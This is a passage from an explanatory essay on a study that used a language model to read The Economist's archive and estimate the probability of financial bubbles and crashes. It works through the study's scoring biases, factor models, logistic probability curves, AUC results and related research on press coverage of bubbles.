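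Questions with the same meaning can produce different scores. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8 for one wording, and 20%, 35% and 45% for a slightly different wording. The most likely answer jumps from 7 to 8, although the probabilities have not changed much. The average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, rises only from 7.1 to 7.25. Some companies that run language models don't let researchers see these probabilities, but asking the same question several times and averaging the answers has a similar effect.

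The order of the questions can matter too, because a language model that answers several in a row bases each answer partly on its earlier ones. After giving speculation an 8, it may be more likely to give euphoria an 8. This is a particular risk for the dynamic factor model. If the scores rise together partly because the answers influence one another, the factor model will pick up a common movement that isn't in the articles. Asking each question separately removes this influence, but the language model then has to read each article several times.

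Researchers normally test for these problems by scoring a sample of articles with several versions of each question and more than one language model. If the monthly series rise and fall together, the exact wording matters little. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because developers train them on much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

### Comparing the scores with other evidence

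Comparing the model's scores with those of human readers would give more independent evidence. Researchers could draw 30 financial articles at random from each of 17 decades, 510 in all, and ask two or more people to score them without seeing the model's answers. At three minutes an article, each reader would need about 26 hours. The readers would disagree to some extent, so the model should be judged against how closely they agree with one another. If two readers' scores have a correlation of 0.7, a correlation of 0.7 between the model and a reader is about as good as anyone could expect.

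The comparison needs to cover each period separately. A model's scores could match the readers' scores well overall and still be two points too low for articles from the 1850s. Thirty articles from a period are enough to reveal an error of that size, but detecting a half-point gap would take several hundred. The readers also need to know how people wrote at the time, so historians of finance are a better choice than students. However, historians will recognise the railway mania when they read about it, and knowing how it ended could affect their scores.

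Some newspaper indices can be tested against official statistics. Kwon and colleagues found that their sentiment indices closely tracked the corresponding data, which is good evidence that their language model had extracted real information about the economy from the press. But no statistical office publishes a monthly measure of speculation, let alone one that begins in 1843. Prices and trading volumes are available for some markets, but as Fama points out, they can boom for sound reasons.

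## How far the press overstated the risk of a crash

The press-implied crash probability is the language model's reading of how likely the articles suggest a major crash is within six months. It averaged about 20%, but major crashes followed only 5.7% of the time, according to 中财网 and Sputnik. Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis call this "crying wolf".

The gap is too large to be due to chance. The archive covers 170 years, or 340 half-years. If the 5.7% refers to one market over that period, about 19 half-years contained a major crash, or roughly one every nine years. At a true rate of 20%, about 68 would have, and chance would rarely have moved that number by more than 15.

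Neither news report explains how large a fall counted as a major crash, or in which market. The frequency of crashes gives a rough idea of the size. A market with a 5.7% chance of a crash in each half-year has a 21% chance of at least one in two years (1 − 0.943⁴). Greenwood, Shleifer and You found that falls of 40% hit 14% of American industries and 24% of foreign ones over two years. Whole markets swing less than single industries, so if the researchers counted falls in whole markets, their threshold was probably below 40%.

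The definition of a crash also affects how bad the overstatement looks. Suppose prices later fall by at least 20% in 15% of cases, and by at least 35% in 5% of cases. A journalist who counts any fall of at least 20% as a crash and puts the chance at 15% is right, but a researcher who counts only falls of at least 35% would conclude that the journalist had overstated the risk threefold.

### Correcting for the overstatement

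Because the articles overstate the risk of a crash, a reader will want to adjust a particular warning downwards. Subtracting the average error of 14.3 percentage points doesn't work, because a press-implied risk of 10% would fall below zero. Multiplying by 5.7 ÷ 20 keeps the risk positive, but would reduce even a press-implied risk of 100% to 28.5%.

Statisticians usually avoid both problems by working with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, and a 5.7% chance has odds of 0.057 ÷ 0.943 = 0.060. The natural logarithms of these odds are −1.39 and −2.81. Going from 20% to 5.7% therefore subtracts 1.42 from the log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds by 0.242. The same shift can correct any other press-implied probability.

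| Press-implied probability | Odds | Odds × 0.242 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.027 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.060 | 5.7% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.242 | 19% |
| 80% | 4.00 | 0.967 | 49% |

In a month when the articles imply an even chance of a crash, the corrected probability is about one in five, which is still more than three times the base rate.

This correction is an illustration, not the researchers' own procedure, and its accuracy depends on how the press-implied probability moved over time, which the published average of 20% doesn't show. If the probability stayed close to 20% throughout, the table is about right. But if it was 5% in four months out of five and 80% in the fifth, the average would still be 20%, and multiplying the odds by 0.242 would only lower it to 11%, nearly twice the true frequency of 5.7%. To reach 5.7%, the odds would have to be multiplied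 by about 0.09, which would reduce a press-implied 50% to 8% instead of 19%.

The correction also assumes that journalists misjudged only the level of risk, not how much it changed. If they overreact to every scare, the correction should also shrink the swings in the implied risk. For example, halving each month's distance from the usual log-odds would turn a press-implied risk of 50% into 11%. Researchers can estimate the right amount of shrinkage from past crashes, but with only about 19 crashes, the estimate would not be very precise.

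None of this applies to the 97% figure for September 2026, which is the probability of a bubble.

### Why exaggerated warnings can still be useful

"The press cries wolf all the time," Grotteria said in a statement that Wilkins quotes, adding that what matters is "whether they are warning louder than usual." Journalists' warnings vary in strength, whereas the boy in the fable shouts the same way whether or not there is a wolf, so the villagers can't tell when the danger is real.

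In an invented history of 1,000 months, the press-implied probability of a crash is 40% in 200 loud months and 15% in 800 quiet ones, for an average of 20%. A crash follows within six months for 57 of the 1,000 months, or 5.7%.

| | Months | Press-implied probability | Crashes that followed if loudness is informative | Crashes that followed if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 200 | 40% | 34 (17%) | 11 (5.5%) |
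| Quiet | 800 | 15% | 23 (2.9%) | 46 (5.8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 57 (5.7%) | 57 (5.7%) |

The articles could exaggerate the risk in both loud and quiet months and still be informative, if a crash were about six times as likely after a loud month as after a quiet one. The overall averages would be the same if loudness were unrelated to crashes and the warnings were worthless. The gap between 20% and 5.7% therefore doesn't show whether the press is worth listening to, which depends on the timing of the warnings.

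Sputnik reports that crashes followed when the bubble index rose above 40% to 50%. This is some evidence that a high reading signals a greater risk of a crash, but it is hard to weigh without a limit on how soon the crash must follow. In a market that has a major crash every nine years or so, a crash will eventually follow any reading, high or low.

The result also depends heavily on which period defines the usual level of warning. Suppose the press-implied probability is 15% for many years, then rises to 35% during a long boom and stays there. Four years into the boom, the average for the previous five years is already 31%, so a comparison with recent years would make the warnings look almost normal. This could happen in practice, since the dot-com boom lasted more than four years. Comparing each month with the whole archive avoids this problem but creates another. If editors became steadily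 more alarmist over the twentieth century, the probability would look unusually high in most later months even when nothing was wrong.

### Why the warnings outnumbered the crashes

Journalists have good reasons to warn of crashes too often. Readers remember when a newspaper misses a crash but mostly forget its false alarms. An editor who thinks a missed crash is ten times as damaging as a false alarm should print a warning whenever the chance of a crash is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Each warning is then a sensible choice, even though most will prove wrong. Many early readers of *The Economist* were merchants and bankers, who had particular reason to want warnings, because a lender loses the whole loan if a borrower fails but gains only the interest if the borrower thrives.

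Investors overstate the risk of a crash too. The economist Robert Shiller has surveyed American investors since 1989, asking them for the probability of a crash like those of 1929 or 1987 in the next six months. Their average answer has been close to 20%, although crashes on that scale are very rare. Investors don't sell newspapers, so the commercial value of alarm is less likely to explain the whole gap. But they do read newspapers, which may raise their estimates. When Shiller analysed the answers with William Goetzmann and Dasol Kim, they found that investors thought a crash more likely after market falls that the financial press had made prominent.

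A warning can also be right about the risk and still not come true. If a warning correctly puts the chance of a crash at 20%, there should be no crash four times out of five. This can explain why a single warning didn't come true, but not why the press overstated the risk on average over 170 years, unless the warnings helped to prevent crashes. A central bank that reads about reckless lending and raises interest rates early may stop a boom before it becomes dangerous, which would make the original warning look like a false alarm.

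A better defence of the journalists is that someone who writes that railway shares are bound to collapse seldom gives a date. As calculated earlier, a 21% chance of a crash within two years is the same risk as a 5.7% chance within six months. If the writer meant the two-year risk and a language model treated it as a six-month forecast, that would explain almost the whole gap between 20% and 5.7% without any exaggeration by the journalist. Julian Robertson, one of the investors whom CEIBS describes as right but early, would have been judged to be raising false alarms in a six-month test for most of the late 1990s.

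The chance of a crash also rises with the number of markets covered. If four markets each have an independent 5.7% chance of a crash, there is a 21% chance that at least one will crash. Journalists who cover the whole world can therefore reasonably expect a crash somewhere much more often than in any one country.

The language model may also have read more alarm into the articles than the journalists intended. Journalists rarely state a probability, and even experts disagree about what ordinary words imply. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A language model has the same difficulty turning "we cannot rule out a panic" into a number, and a small tendency towards higher numbers would affect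 the whole archive.

Articles that don't mention a crash could matter even more. Suppose a month has 230 financial articles, of which 30 discuss a possible crash and imply a 25% chance of one. If the model gives the other 200 the base rate of 5.7%, the month's average is about 8%. If it instead gives them 19% on average, because it has to return a number and tends to pick a fairly low round one, the month's average is about 20%. Most of the apparent alarm would then come from articles about other subjects, such as dividends and bond yields. Bybee's method had some protection against this because the model could answer "uncertain", as Bybee explained to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

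When Bybee's model predicted a direction for the S&P 500, it predicted a fall nearly twice as often as a rise, in a period when the index rose enormously. That pessimism could have come from the headlines or from the model. Bybee found that the model's expectations closely matched surveys of investors and executives, but this doesn't rule out a bias in the model, because the comparison used correlations, which measure whether two series rise and fall together. A model whose forecasts were always 15 points too low would have the same correlation with a survey as one without that bias.

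### Telling the explanations apart

The cause matters because, as with errors in the article scores, only a steady overstatement is harmless. If journalists exaggerate more when public interest in the stock market is high, the index could show a higher risk of a crash when only public interest has risen.

The simplest test is to give the language model articles that contain no information about financial risk, much as Chaudhry proposed using celebrity gossip, and ask for the probability of a crash. An average answer near 20% would suggest that most of the alarm came from the model, while one near 5% would make the articles the more likely source. Repeating the test with articles from several periods would show whether the model's baseline estimate changes with the style of the writing.

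Human readers could then take articles that do discuss a crash and estimate the probability that each writer seemed to have in mind. If they typically answered 10% where the model gave 25%, the model's estimates would be too high, but if they also answered 25%, the alarm would come from the articles themselves.

Researchers could test whether journalists exaggerate to attract attention by comparing *The Economist*'s leading articles with its routine market reports. An editor gains much more from a striking leader than from a striking paragraph on the week's share prices. If the leaders implied a much higher crash probability than reports on the same market in the same week, commercial or editorial motives would be a likely cause. A fixed bias in the language model could not explain the difference, because the same model would have read both. But leaders tend to deal with larger dangers, so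 some difference would be natural even if no writer exaggerated.

Researchers could use price data to test the timing of the warnings, by counting the crashes that came between seven and 24 months after the loudest ones and comparing that with the number after quiet months. American industry booms that crashed kept rising for an average of six months after they qualified as booms, so a journalist who warned of a crash at that point would often have looked wrong after six months but right after two years.

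## How article scores became a bubble probability

The researchers had several scores for each month and needed a single probability. Press accounts name only one of their three models, the dynamic factor model. Sputnik and The Intellectualist describe the other two only as alternatives. No account explains how any of the three sets its weights, or how the researchers turned an index value into a probability. But both steps have standard textbook versions, which show how the same articles could produce 40% in one model and 97% in another.

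### Choosing the weights

The scores first need a common scale, because a half-point rise is more significant for a score that rarely moves than for one that often moves by a full point. Researchers usually subtract a score's historical average from each month's value and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the score typically differs from its average. If the speculation score averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a monthly score of 3.25 becomes (3.25 − 2.0) ÷ 0.5 = 2.5.

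The simplest index is the average of these standardised scores. It has no weights to estimate, so none can be fitted to chance patterns in past data. But a useless score counts as much as a good one, and if two questions measure nearly the same thing, that thing counts twice.

Another option is to choose the weights that best separate past bubbles from normal months. This fits the weights directly to what researchers want to identify, but luck can easily distort them when there are only 22 bubbles to learn from. If researchers tried 20 worthless scores, unrelated to one another and each with a 5% chance of looking useful by accident, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

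The two unnamed models may use these methods or quite different ones.

### The dynamic factor model

A dynamic factor model can set its weights without a list of past bubbles. It assumes that one hidden quantity, the factor, drives all the scores, and it estimates the factor from the way they move together. In its simplest form it has two equations:

xᵢₜ = λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ

fₜ = φfₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here xᵢₜ is the standardised score for question i in month t, and fₜ is the factor in that month. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the score responds to the factor, and eᵢₜ is noise that affects only that score. In the second equation, φ is the proportion of the factor that carries over from one month to the next, and uₜ is a random change. With a φ of 0.9, a factor of 2.0 would fall, on average, to 1.8 the next month and about 0.6 after a year.

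Nobody can observe the factor or the loadings, so a computer has to estimate both. It can start with a rough guess at the factor, such as the simple average of the scores. It measures how closely each score follows that guess, which gives a first set of loadings. It then uses the loadings to improve its estimate of the factor, giving more weight to the scores that followed the guess most closely, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

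The following invented example shows how uneven the weights can become. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, and so does the factor, so the noise in a score with loading λ has a variance of 1 − λ². If each month is treated separately, the best weight for a score is proportional to its loading divided by its noise variance.

| Score | Loading | Noise variance | Share of the weight | Value this month |
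|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 0.9 | 0.19 | 58.4% | 2.1 |
| Euphoria | 0.8 | 0.36 | 27.4% | 1.8 |
| Valuation worries | 0.6 | 0.64 | 11.6% | 0.4 |
| Regulatory warnings | 0.2 | 0.96 | 2.6% | −0.4 |

The month's weighted average is 1.76, and its simple average is 0.98. The standard deviation is 0.88 for the weighted index and 0.72 for the simple one, so the month is 2.0 standard deviations above normal on the weighted index but about 1.35 on the simple one.

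Speculation gets more than half the weight because it moves closely with the other scores, while regulatory warnings get little because they mostly move independently. This makes sense if the shared movement is speculation and everything else is noise. But the model sets the weights only by how closely the scores move together, whatever the reason. Scores that rose together only because of the order of the questions would get too much weight. And a run of official warnings could be the best available sign of a bubble but still get almost no weight, because the other scores didn't rise at the same time.

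The second equation brings in evidence from earlier months. Suppose last month's estimate of the factor was 1.0 and φ is 0.9, so the model predicts 0.9 for this month, but the new scores alone point to 2.0. The model moves only part of the way from its prediction to the new evidence. If it moves 60% of the way, the new estimate is 0.9 + 0.6 × (2.0 − 0.9) = 1.56. The noisier the scores, the smaller the move, so a single month of high scores has less effect than several in a row.

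Researchers often refine the estimates for past months using scores from later months. This smooths the history, but nobody could have calculated it at the time. If articles from April and May 2000 help determine the index for March 2000, the index will look more reliable at the peak of the dot-com boom than it could have been then. The latest month's figure can't yet be refined this way, so comparing it with a refined figure for 2000 isn't quite fair.

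The textbook model is also awkward for studying bubbles, because its factor tends to jump when a shock arrives and then fade, whereas prices in a bubble usually build up over months or years and then collapse. *Modeling Common Bubbles* uses a "mixed causal non-causal" dynamic factor model, in which the factor depends on its own future values as well as its past ones. In a purely non-causal version with a coefficient of 0.9, the factor grows by about 11% a month before a large shock and drops suddenly after it, much as prices do in a bubble. The textbook model can still follow a slow rise, because new scores keep raising its estimate, but it tends to lag.

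### From an index value to a probability

An index value of 2.0 says how unusual a month's coverage is, but not how likely a bubble is. The usual way to get from one to the other is to fit a logistic curve to months whose status researchers think they know:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + bz

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a bubble, where p is the probability of a bubble and z is how many standard deviations the index is above its mean. The intercept a sets the probability in an average month, and the slope b determines how quickly the probability rises with the index. A computer finds the values of a and b that make the historical record of bubble and normal months most probable.

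Suppose two models both have an intercept of −2.2, but one has a slope of 0.9 and the other a slope of 2.8.

| Index (standard deviations from the mean) | Probability with slope 0.9 | Probability with slope 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 21% | 65% |
| 2 | 40% | 97% |
| 3 | 62% | 99.8% |

At two standard deviations above the mean, the log-odds in the first model are −2.2 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.4, which is a probability of 40%. In the second model they are −2.2 + 2.8 × 2 = 3.4, or 97%. Both models give the same probability for an average month, and the latest coverage is unusual in both, but their bubble probabilities at this level differ by 57 percentage points.

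The example slightly exaggerates the gap if researchers fit both curves to the same history. Fitting a logistic curve with an intercept makes its average probability equal the share of months that were bubbles. If the index follows a bell curve, the probabilities average about 13% with the slope of 0.9 and 25% with the slope of 2.8, so the two curves can't both match the same share. The steeper curve would need an intercept of about −3.8 to average 13%. It would then give 86% instead of 97% in the example, still more than double the flatter curve's figure.

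The slope should be steep only if the index separates bubble months from normal months well. If the index follows a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of month, a slope of 0.9 means that it is higher in a randomly chosen bubble month than in a randomly chosen normal month about 74% of the time, and a slope of 2.8 means about 98%. A researcher deciding whether to believe a very high probability can therefore check whether the index has separated past bubbles from normal months as cleanly as the slope implies.

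A probability can also be high without a steep curve, if evidence builds up over several months. Some models assume the market is always in one of two hidden states, normal or bubble, and that each state usually lasts a long time. They update the probability every month instead of calculating it from the latest index value alone. Suppose the probability of a bubble starts at 13%, and each of the next eight months brings coverage that is twice as common in bubbles as in normal times. If the state doesn't change, the odds double eight times, from 0.15 to about 38, and the probability reaches 97%.

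No single month in that example is very alarming. The calculation treats each month as independent evidence, but the same journalists may have spent all eight writing about the same few companies. If the eight months contain only two independent pieces of evidence, the probability should be about 37%. A dynamic factor model can include hidden states of this kind, but press coverage of the LBS–Cambridge model does not indicate whether it does.

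### Which months count as bubbles

A logistic curve depends heavily on which months researchers label as bubbles. 中财网 reports that the team compared the language in the articles with 22 known bubbles, but "known" overstates how certain those labels are. The historian William Quinn writes in Financial History that identifying bubbles is "never as easy as it looks in hindsight".

Suppose the index has been close to two standard deviations above its mean in 50 past months, and 20 of them belong to episodes on the list. A similar reading today would suggest a probability of about 40%. If ten of the other 30 months came during a boom that faded quietly, which researchers left out because nobody remembers it as a bubble, adding it would raise the figure to 60%. A list made up mostly of booms that ended in disaster would also make the index measure the chance that people will later call the present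 a bubble, which is narrower than overpricing.

Even some famous events are debatable examples of bubbles. In a passage that Wilkins quotes, the researchers include the Savings and Loan crisis among the bubbles their index identified. Hundreds of American savings institutions failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, after many had lent heavily on property. Economists might disagree about whether to call that a property bubble or blame reckless lending by institutions whose depositors had government insurance.

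Even when everyone agrees there was a bubble, its dates can be uncertain. Queirós dates the dot-com boom from October 1995 to March 2000, which is 54 months. It would be 40 months long if it started with Greenspan's remark about irrational exuberance in December 1996, and only 13 if it started in March 1999, when software shares first met Greenwood, Shleifer and You's definition of a boom.

Dating a bubble's start earlier tends to flatten the probability curve, because coverage is often still calm when a bubble begins. If the index averaged 1.5 in the 40 months from December 1996 but 0.2 in the 14 months before them, counting all 54 as bubble months would lower the bubble's average to 1.16. Bubble months would then look more like normal ones, and a given rise in the index would raise the probability by less.

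The end date also matters, because if researchers count the collapse as part of the bubble, they will find that worried coverage is a sign of a bubble. The index could then give its highest readings when most of the damage is over. Ending each episode at the peak avoids this, but the peak is obvious only afterwards.

### How common bubbles are

The probability also depends on the base rate of bubble months, which varies with what counts as a market. If each of the 22 episodes lasted three years, there would be 792 bubble months. Tracking ten countries separately for 170 years gives 20,400 country-months, of which 3.9% would be bubble months. Tracking only whether any of the ten countries had a bubble gives 2,040 months, of which 39% would be bubble months if no two episodes overlapped.

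If coverage like this month's is five times as common in bubble months as in normal ones, it multiplies the odds of a bubble by five. The same articles would then turn a base rate of 3.9% into a probability of 17%, and a base rate of 39% into 76%. A reader told that there is a 76% chance of a bubble somewhere in the world might also mistake that for the chance of one in American technology shares.

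Techkoll reports that 40% is far above the historical average, which is one clue to the real base rate. If the researchers used a logistic curve or something similar, bubble months must make up much less than 40% of the record.

With so few episodes, the slope of the curve, 0.9, is also uncertain. Coverage in one month of the railway mania closely resembled coverage in the next, so the 792 bubble months are nearer to 22 independent observations than to 792. If the average index value varies by about one standard deviation from one bubble to another, the slope could plausibly lie between 0.5 and 1.3. With the intercept fixed at −2.2, the probability at two standard deviations would then lie between 23% and 60%. Treating every month as independent would give the index's typical rise in a bubble to within about 0.07 standard deviations, narrowing the slope to between 0.83 and 0.97 and the probability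 to between 37% and 44%.

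## How well the index picked out past bubbles

Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis tested their index by comparing its values during the 22 bubbles on their list with those in normal months. Press accounts name only four of the bubbles (the railway mania, the Savings and Loan crisis, the dot-com boom and the housing boom before 2008) and do not explain who compiled the list or how the researchers dated each episode. A list published by someone else before the study would be safest, because the researchers could not have left out a bubble that their index missed.

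All four named bubbles took place mainly in Britain or the United States, although the list covers ten countries. *The Economist* has probably always followed London and New York more closely than most other markets, so these bubbles may be among the easier ones to pick out.

### The four named episodes

The dot-com boom gave the clearest result. The dynamic factor model put the probability of a bubble at 92% at the peak in 2000, according to Sputnik. In April 1998, almost two years before the Nasdaq peaked, The Economist had already run a leading article headed "America's bubble economy", which would be easy for a language model to score.

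In June 2005 The Economist called the worldwide rise in house prices "the biggest bubble in history", about a year before American prices peaked. The researchers say their index identified this boom, though press accounts give no figure for it.

The researchers also count the Savings and Loan crisis among the index's successes, but this result is harder to interpret. While American savings institutions were failing, share prices crashed around the world in October 1987, and Japanese shares rose to a peak in December 1989 and then collapsed. If the researchers built a single index from the whole magazine, articles about Japanese shares could have raised it during the American crisis, and they would have mistaken that rise for a sign of the crisis.

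The railway mania is on the list, but the researchers do not mention it among the successes in the passage Wilkins quotes, and no press account gives a figure for it. It is a hard case for any measure that compares warnings with their usual level, because the archive starts in 1843 and railway shares peaked in 1845. A reader at the time would have had about two years of articles to compare with, though researchers today can also use later decades. The articles themselves were probably informative, since Quinn, Turner and Walker's word count from *The Times* peaks in the same year.

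The researchers write that the index "successfully identifies many historical bubble episodes", which implies that it missed some. Press accounts do not list the missed episodes, but the overall test results give a rough idea of how many there could be.

### What an AUC of 74% means

The main result is an AUC, short for "area under the curve". To calculate it, researchers pair every bubble month with every normal month and find the share of pairs in which the index is higher in the bubble month. For example, if the index stood at 60 and 40 in two bubble months, and at 20, 30 and 45 in three normal months, it would be higher in the bubble month in five of the six pairs, giving an AUC of about 0.83.

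| | Normal month at 20 | Normal month at 30 | Normal month at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble month at 60 | correct | correct | correct |
| Bubble month at 40 | correct | correct | wrong |

The index ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. An index unrelated to bubbles would get about 50%, and a perfect one would get 100%. According to Techkoll, the LBS–Cambridge index scored 74% over all the bubbles and 94% for the dot-com boom.

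These are ranking scores, not probabilities of a bubble. An index that gave every bubble month a probability of 3% and every normal month 2% would have an AUC of 100%, even though its probabilities would be badly wrong. Wilkins presents the 94% as the probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash. Techkoll's description is more likely to be right, because it puts the 94% and the 74% on the same scale, and Sputnik gives a different figure for the probability at the peak.

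中财网 also wrongly reports that the index caught the signal in 74% of bubble periods. The share of bubbles that an index catches depends on how high it has to rise to trigger an alarm. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 months are bubble months, and that the index follows a bell curve of the same width in bubble months as in other months.

| AUC | Level chosen for the alarm | Alarms in the 130 bubble months | Alarms in the 870 normal months | Share of alarms that are right |
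|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | Catches half of the bubble months | 65 | 158 | 29% |
| 74% | Includes 5% of the normal months | 30 | 44 | 41% |
| 94% | Catches half of the bubble months | 65 | 12 | 84% |
| 94% | Includes 5% of the normal months | 92 | 44 | 68% |

With an AUC of 74%, most alarms are false at either level. The index could catch 74% of bubble months, but only by also raising an alarm in 39% of normal months. With an AUC of 94%, an alarm is usually right.

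The test results fit the two lower of the three models' readings for September 2026 better than the high one. In the earlier example, the flatter probability curve, which gave 40%, corresponds to an AUC of 74%. It would give 97% only if the index were more than six standard deviations above its mean. The steeper curve, which gave 97%, corresponds to an AUC of about 98%, higher than the index achieved even for the dot-com boom. This evidence is only suggestive, because press accounts do not specify which of the three models the 74% belongs to, and a model that accumulates evidence over several months can reach a high probability without a steep curve.

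The 74% is uncertain because it rests on only 22 bubbles. The plausible slopes in that example, from 0.5 to 1.3, correspond to AUCs between 64% and 82%, all clearly better than chance.

The overall AUC of 74% and the 94% for one bubble give a rough idea of how the index did on the other 21. If every bubble counts equally and the researchers compared them all with the same normal months, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for the 22 bubbles, so the other 21 must average 73%. If half of the 22 had an AUC of 90%, the other half would average 58%, which is not much better than chance. The same average could come from 22 bubbles that the index picked out moderately well, but the researchers used the word "many" in their summary, which fits a mixture of hits and misses better.

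A slow change in the magazine's style could also raise the AUC. An index could be always higher after 1928, the midpoint of the archive, but otherwise move at random. If three-quarters of the bubble months and half of the normal months came after 1928, that index would rank 62.5% of the pairs correctly without detecting bubbles. Lists of famous bubbles tend to favour recent ones. Researchers can remove this effect by pairing each bubble month only with normal months from the same decade or two.

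### Forecasting the Nasdaq

High readings of the index preceded lower Nasdaq returns over the next 12 to 24 months, according to Techkoll. 中财网 reports that the index reduced the error of 12-month forecasts by 11%. Returns are a useful second test because they can be measured without deciding which months were bubbles. Neither outlet gives the benchmark or the period, or says whether the test was out-of-sample.

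The usual benchmark is a forecast that the return will equal its historical average. An 11% improvement on that would be respectable, but the same improvement on a poor model might mean very little. The size of the gain also depends on how error is measured. Suppose forecasts of the Nasdaq's one-year return typically miss by 25 percentage points. If the 11% refers to the size of the typical miss, the index reduces it to about 22 points. If it refers to the squared error, which economists report more often, the typical miss falls only to 23.6 points. Either way, an investor who used the index would still be far off in most years.

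The 11% reduction in squared error over a year is roughly equivalent to a 0.9% reduction over a month. When a predictor changes slowly, its effect builds up over the year while much of the monthly noise cancels out, so the improvement at 12 months can be nearly 12 times the improvement at one month. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that news about war reduced the squared error of monthly forecasts by 1.35%. The 11% result is therefore about as strong as other good results from newspaper text.

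The test period is probably short. The Nasdaq dates from 1971, so the test can cover at most 55 years, or 42 if it stops where the archive does. One episode could then account for the whole result. Suppose the benchmark forecasts a return of 12% in each of 42 years and its typical miss is 25 points, so that the squared errors add up to 42 × 25² = 26,250. The Nasdaq fell by about 60% in the year after its March 2000 peak, a miss of 72 points. If using the index had lowered that one forecast to −12%, the miss would have been 48 points and the total would have fallen by 72² − 48² = 2,880, or 11%, even if no other forecast improved.

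An out-of-sample test would fit the forecasting equation only to data from before each forecast. If the researchers instead fitted it to the whole period at once, even a worthless predictor would appear to reduce the error a little. With 42 independent years, chance alone would reduce the squared error by at least 11% about 3% of the time. But the index moves slowly and neighbouring years often belong to the same boom, so there may be fewer independent observations. With only 20, a reduction that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

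### Whether a crash followed every high reading

Sputnik reports that crashes followed whenever the index rose above 40% to 50%. This is the most striking result in the press coverage, but also the least well supported. Techkoll, Wilkins and 中财网 do not mention it, and Sputnik does not say within what period the crashes followed, how often the index passed that level or which markets crashed.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the bubble probabilities. If a bubble probability of 45% is accurate, more than half of the months with that reading are not part of a bubble. If a crash followed every month with that reading, crashes were just as certain to follow when there was no bubble. The 40% to 50% may refer to a different quantity, such as the index before it was converted to a probability.

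Suppose the index passed the level on five separate occasions and a crash followed each time. The true chance of a crash after such a reading could still be as low as 55%, because at that rate five out of five would happen by luck 5% of the time. The record would be even weaker evidence if the researchers allowed ten years for each crash. At the base rate of 5.7% per half-year, a crash follows any given month within ten years 69% of the time, so crashes would follow all five randomly chosen months about 16% of the time. Anyone who chose the level after seeing the historical readings could also have set it just high enough to exclude every false alarm.

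### Stocks that crashed with little warning

A study of individual companies seems to contradict the idea that journalists recognise bubbles. In *Bubble Beliefs* (abstract in Capital Spectator's *Research Review*, 2025), Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School and Robin Greenwood examined highly valued American stocks that rose steeply and then crashed. They found that press coverage rarely used the word "bubble", even once the crash had started.

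Powell (2026), in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger*, reports that the researchers identified 5,306 bubbles over 43 years. To qualify, a stock had to have doubled over the previous year and still be rising. Its price had to be more than five times the company's annual sales per share or book value per share (book value is what the accounts show the company owns, minus its debts). The stock then had to fall by at least 50% within the next 24 months. Klement, in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, adds that the price must have doubled within six months, and that about three-quarters of the stocks had halved within a year of their peak.

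Fewer than 10% of the articles about these companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", Powell reports. Professional analysts were no more suspicious. At the peak, they expected an average return of 52% over the next year, compared with 35% for the typical stock, and only 7% of them forecast a fall. The probability of a crash rose from 67% to 75% when analysts' expectations of long-term earnings growth were one standard deviation higher.

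Yahoo and GameStop show how much the coverage could vary. Journalists called GameStop, an American chain of video game shops, a bubble while its shares were still soaring in 2021, but Powell finds little evidence that they recognised one in Yahoo, the internet company, in 1999. Klement, however, reports that talk of a Yahoo bubble increased about a year before the peak, then fell to about half its 1997–98 level by the time the shares collapsed.

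The study does not support the claim that markets worried about a bubble tend not to be in one. O'Mahony makes this inference in *Could all the AI bubble warnings actually be a positive?*, which reports that heavier media coverage went with a slightly lower risk of a crash. But the amount written about a company does not measure how much worry the articles express, and an investor could read a hundred articles about Yahoo without finding any doubts about it.

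The scarcity of warnings before crashes doesn't support the inference either, without a comparison with stocks that did not crash. Suppose two-thirds of all steep rises end in a crash, and journalists warn of a bubble in 10% of those cases but in only 4% of the others. Most crashes would come without a warning, but a stock with a warning would have an 83% chance of crashing. A warning would be reassuring only if journalists warned about a larger share of the rises that did not end in a crash.

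### Single stocks and whole markets

In *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*, Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, disagrees with Cathie Wood, head of the investment firm ARK, who had found it reassuring that so many people were worried about AI hype. Lamont replies that people who live through bubbles usually know about them. Pamphlets, poems and songs mocked the speculation of 1720 at the time. In 1929, the *New York Times* reported on a "speculative orgy" and a "speculative mania", though it rarely used the word "bubble". By March 2000, the economist Franco Modigliani was telling the same newspaper that shares were in a bubble that would burst, and he had been selling shares for about a year.

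Lamont admits to doing no rigorous analysis over time, and the essay's examples all come from periods that ended in a crash. Judging whether talk of bubbles is a useful signal also requires knowing how common it is in normal times. The AUC makes that comparison for *The Economist*, and the 74% figure gives Lamont's argument moderate support. Talk of bubbles can also come late. According to the essay, journalists' mentions of the word "bubble" reached nearly 6,000 in 1999 but peaked in 2002, when most of the damage was over.

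Lamont does not treat such talk as enough evidence of a bubble. The essay, from early 2026, describes plenty of it but concludes that the market was not yet in a bubble. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reports that by November Lamont put the chance of an AI bubble at 70%, partly because well-informed investors were selling shares.

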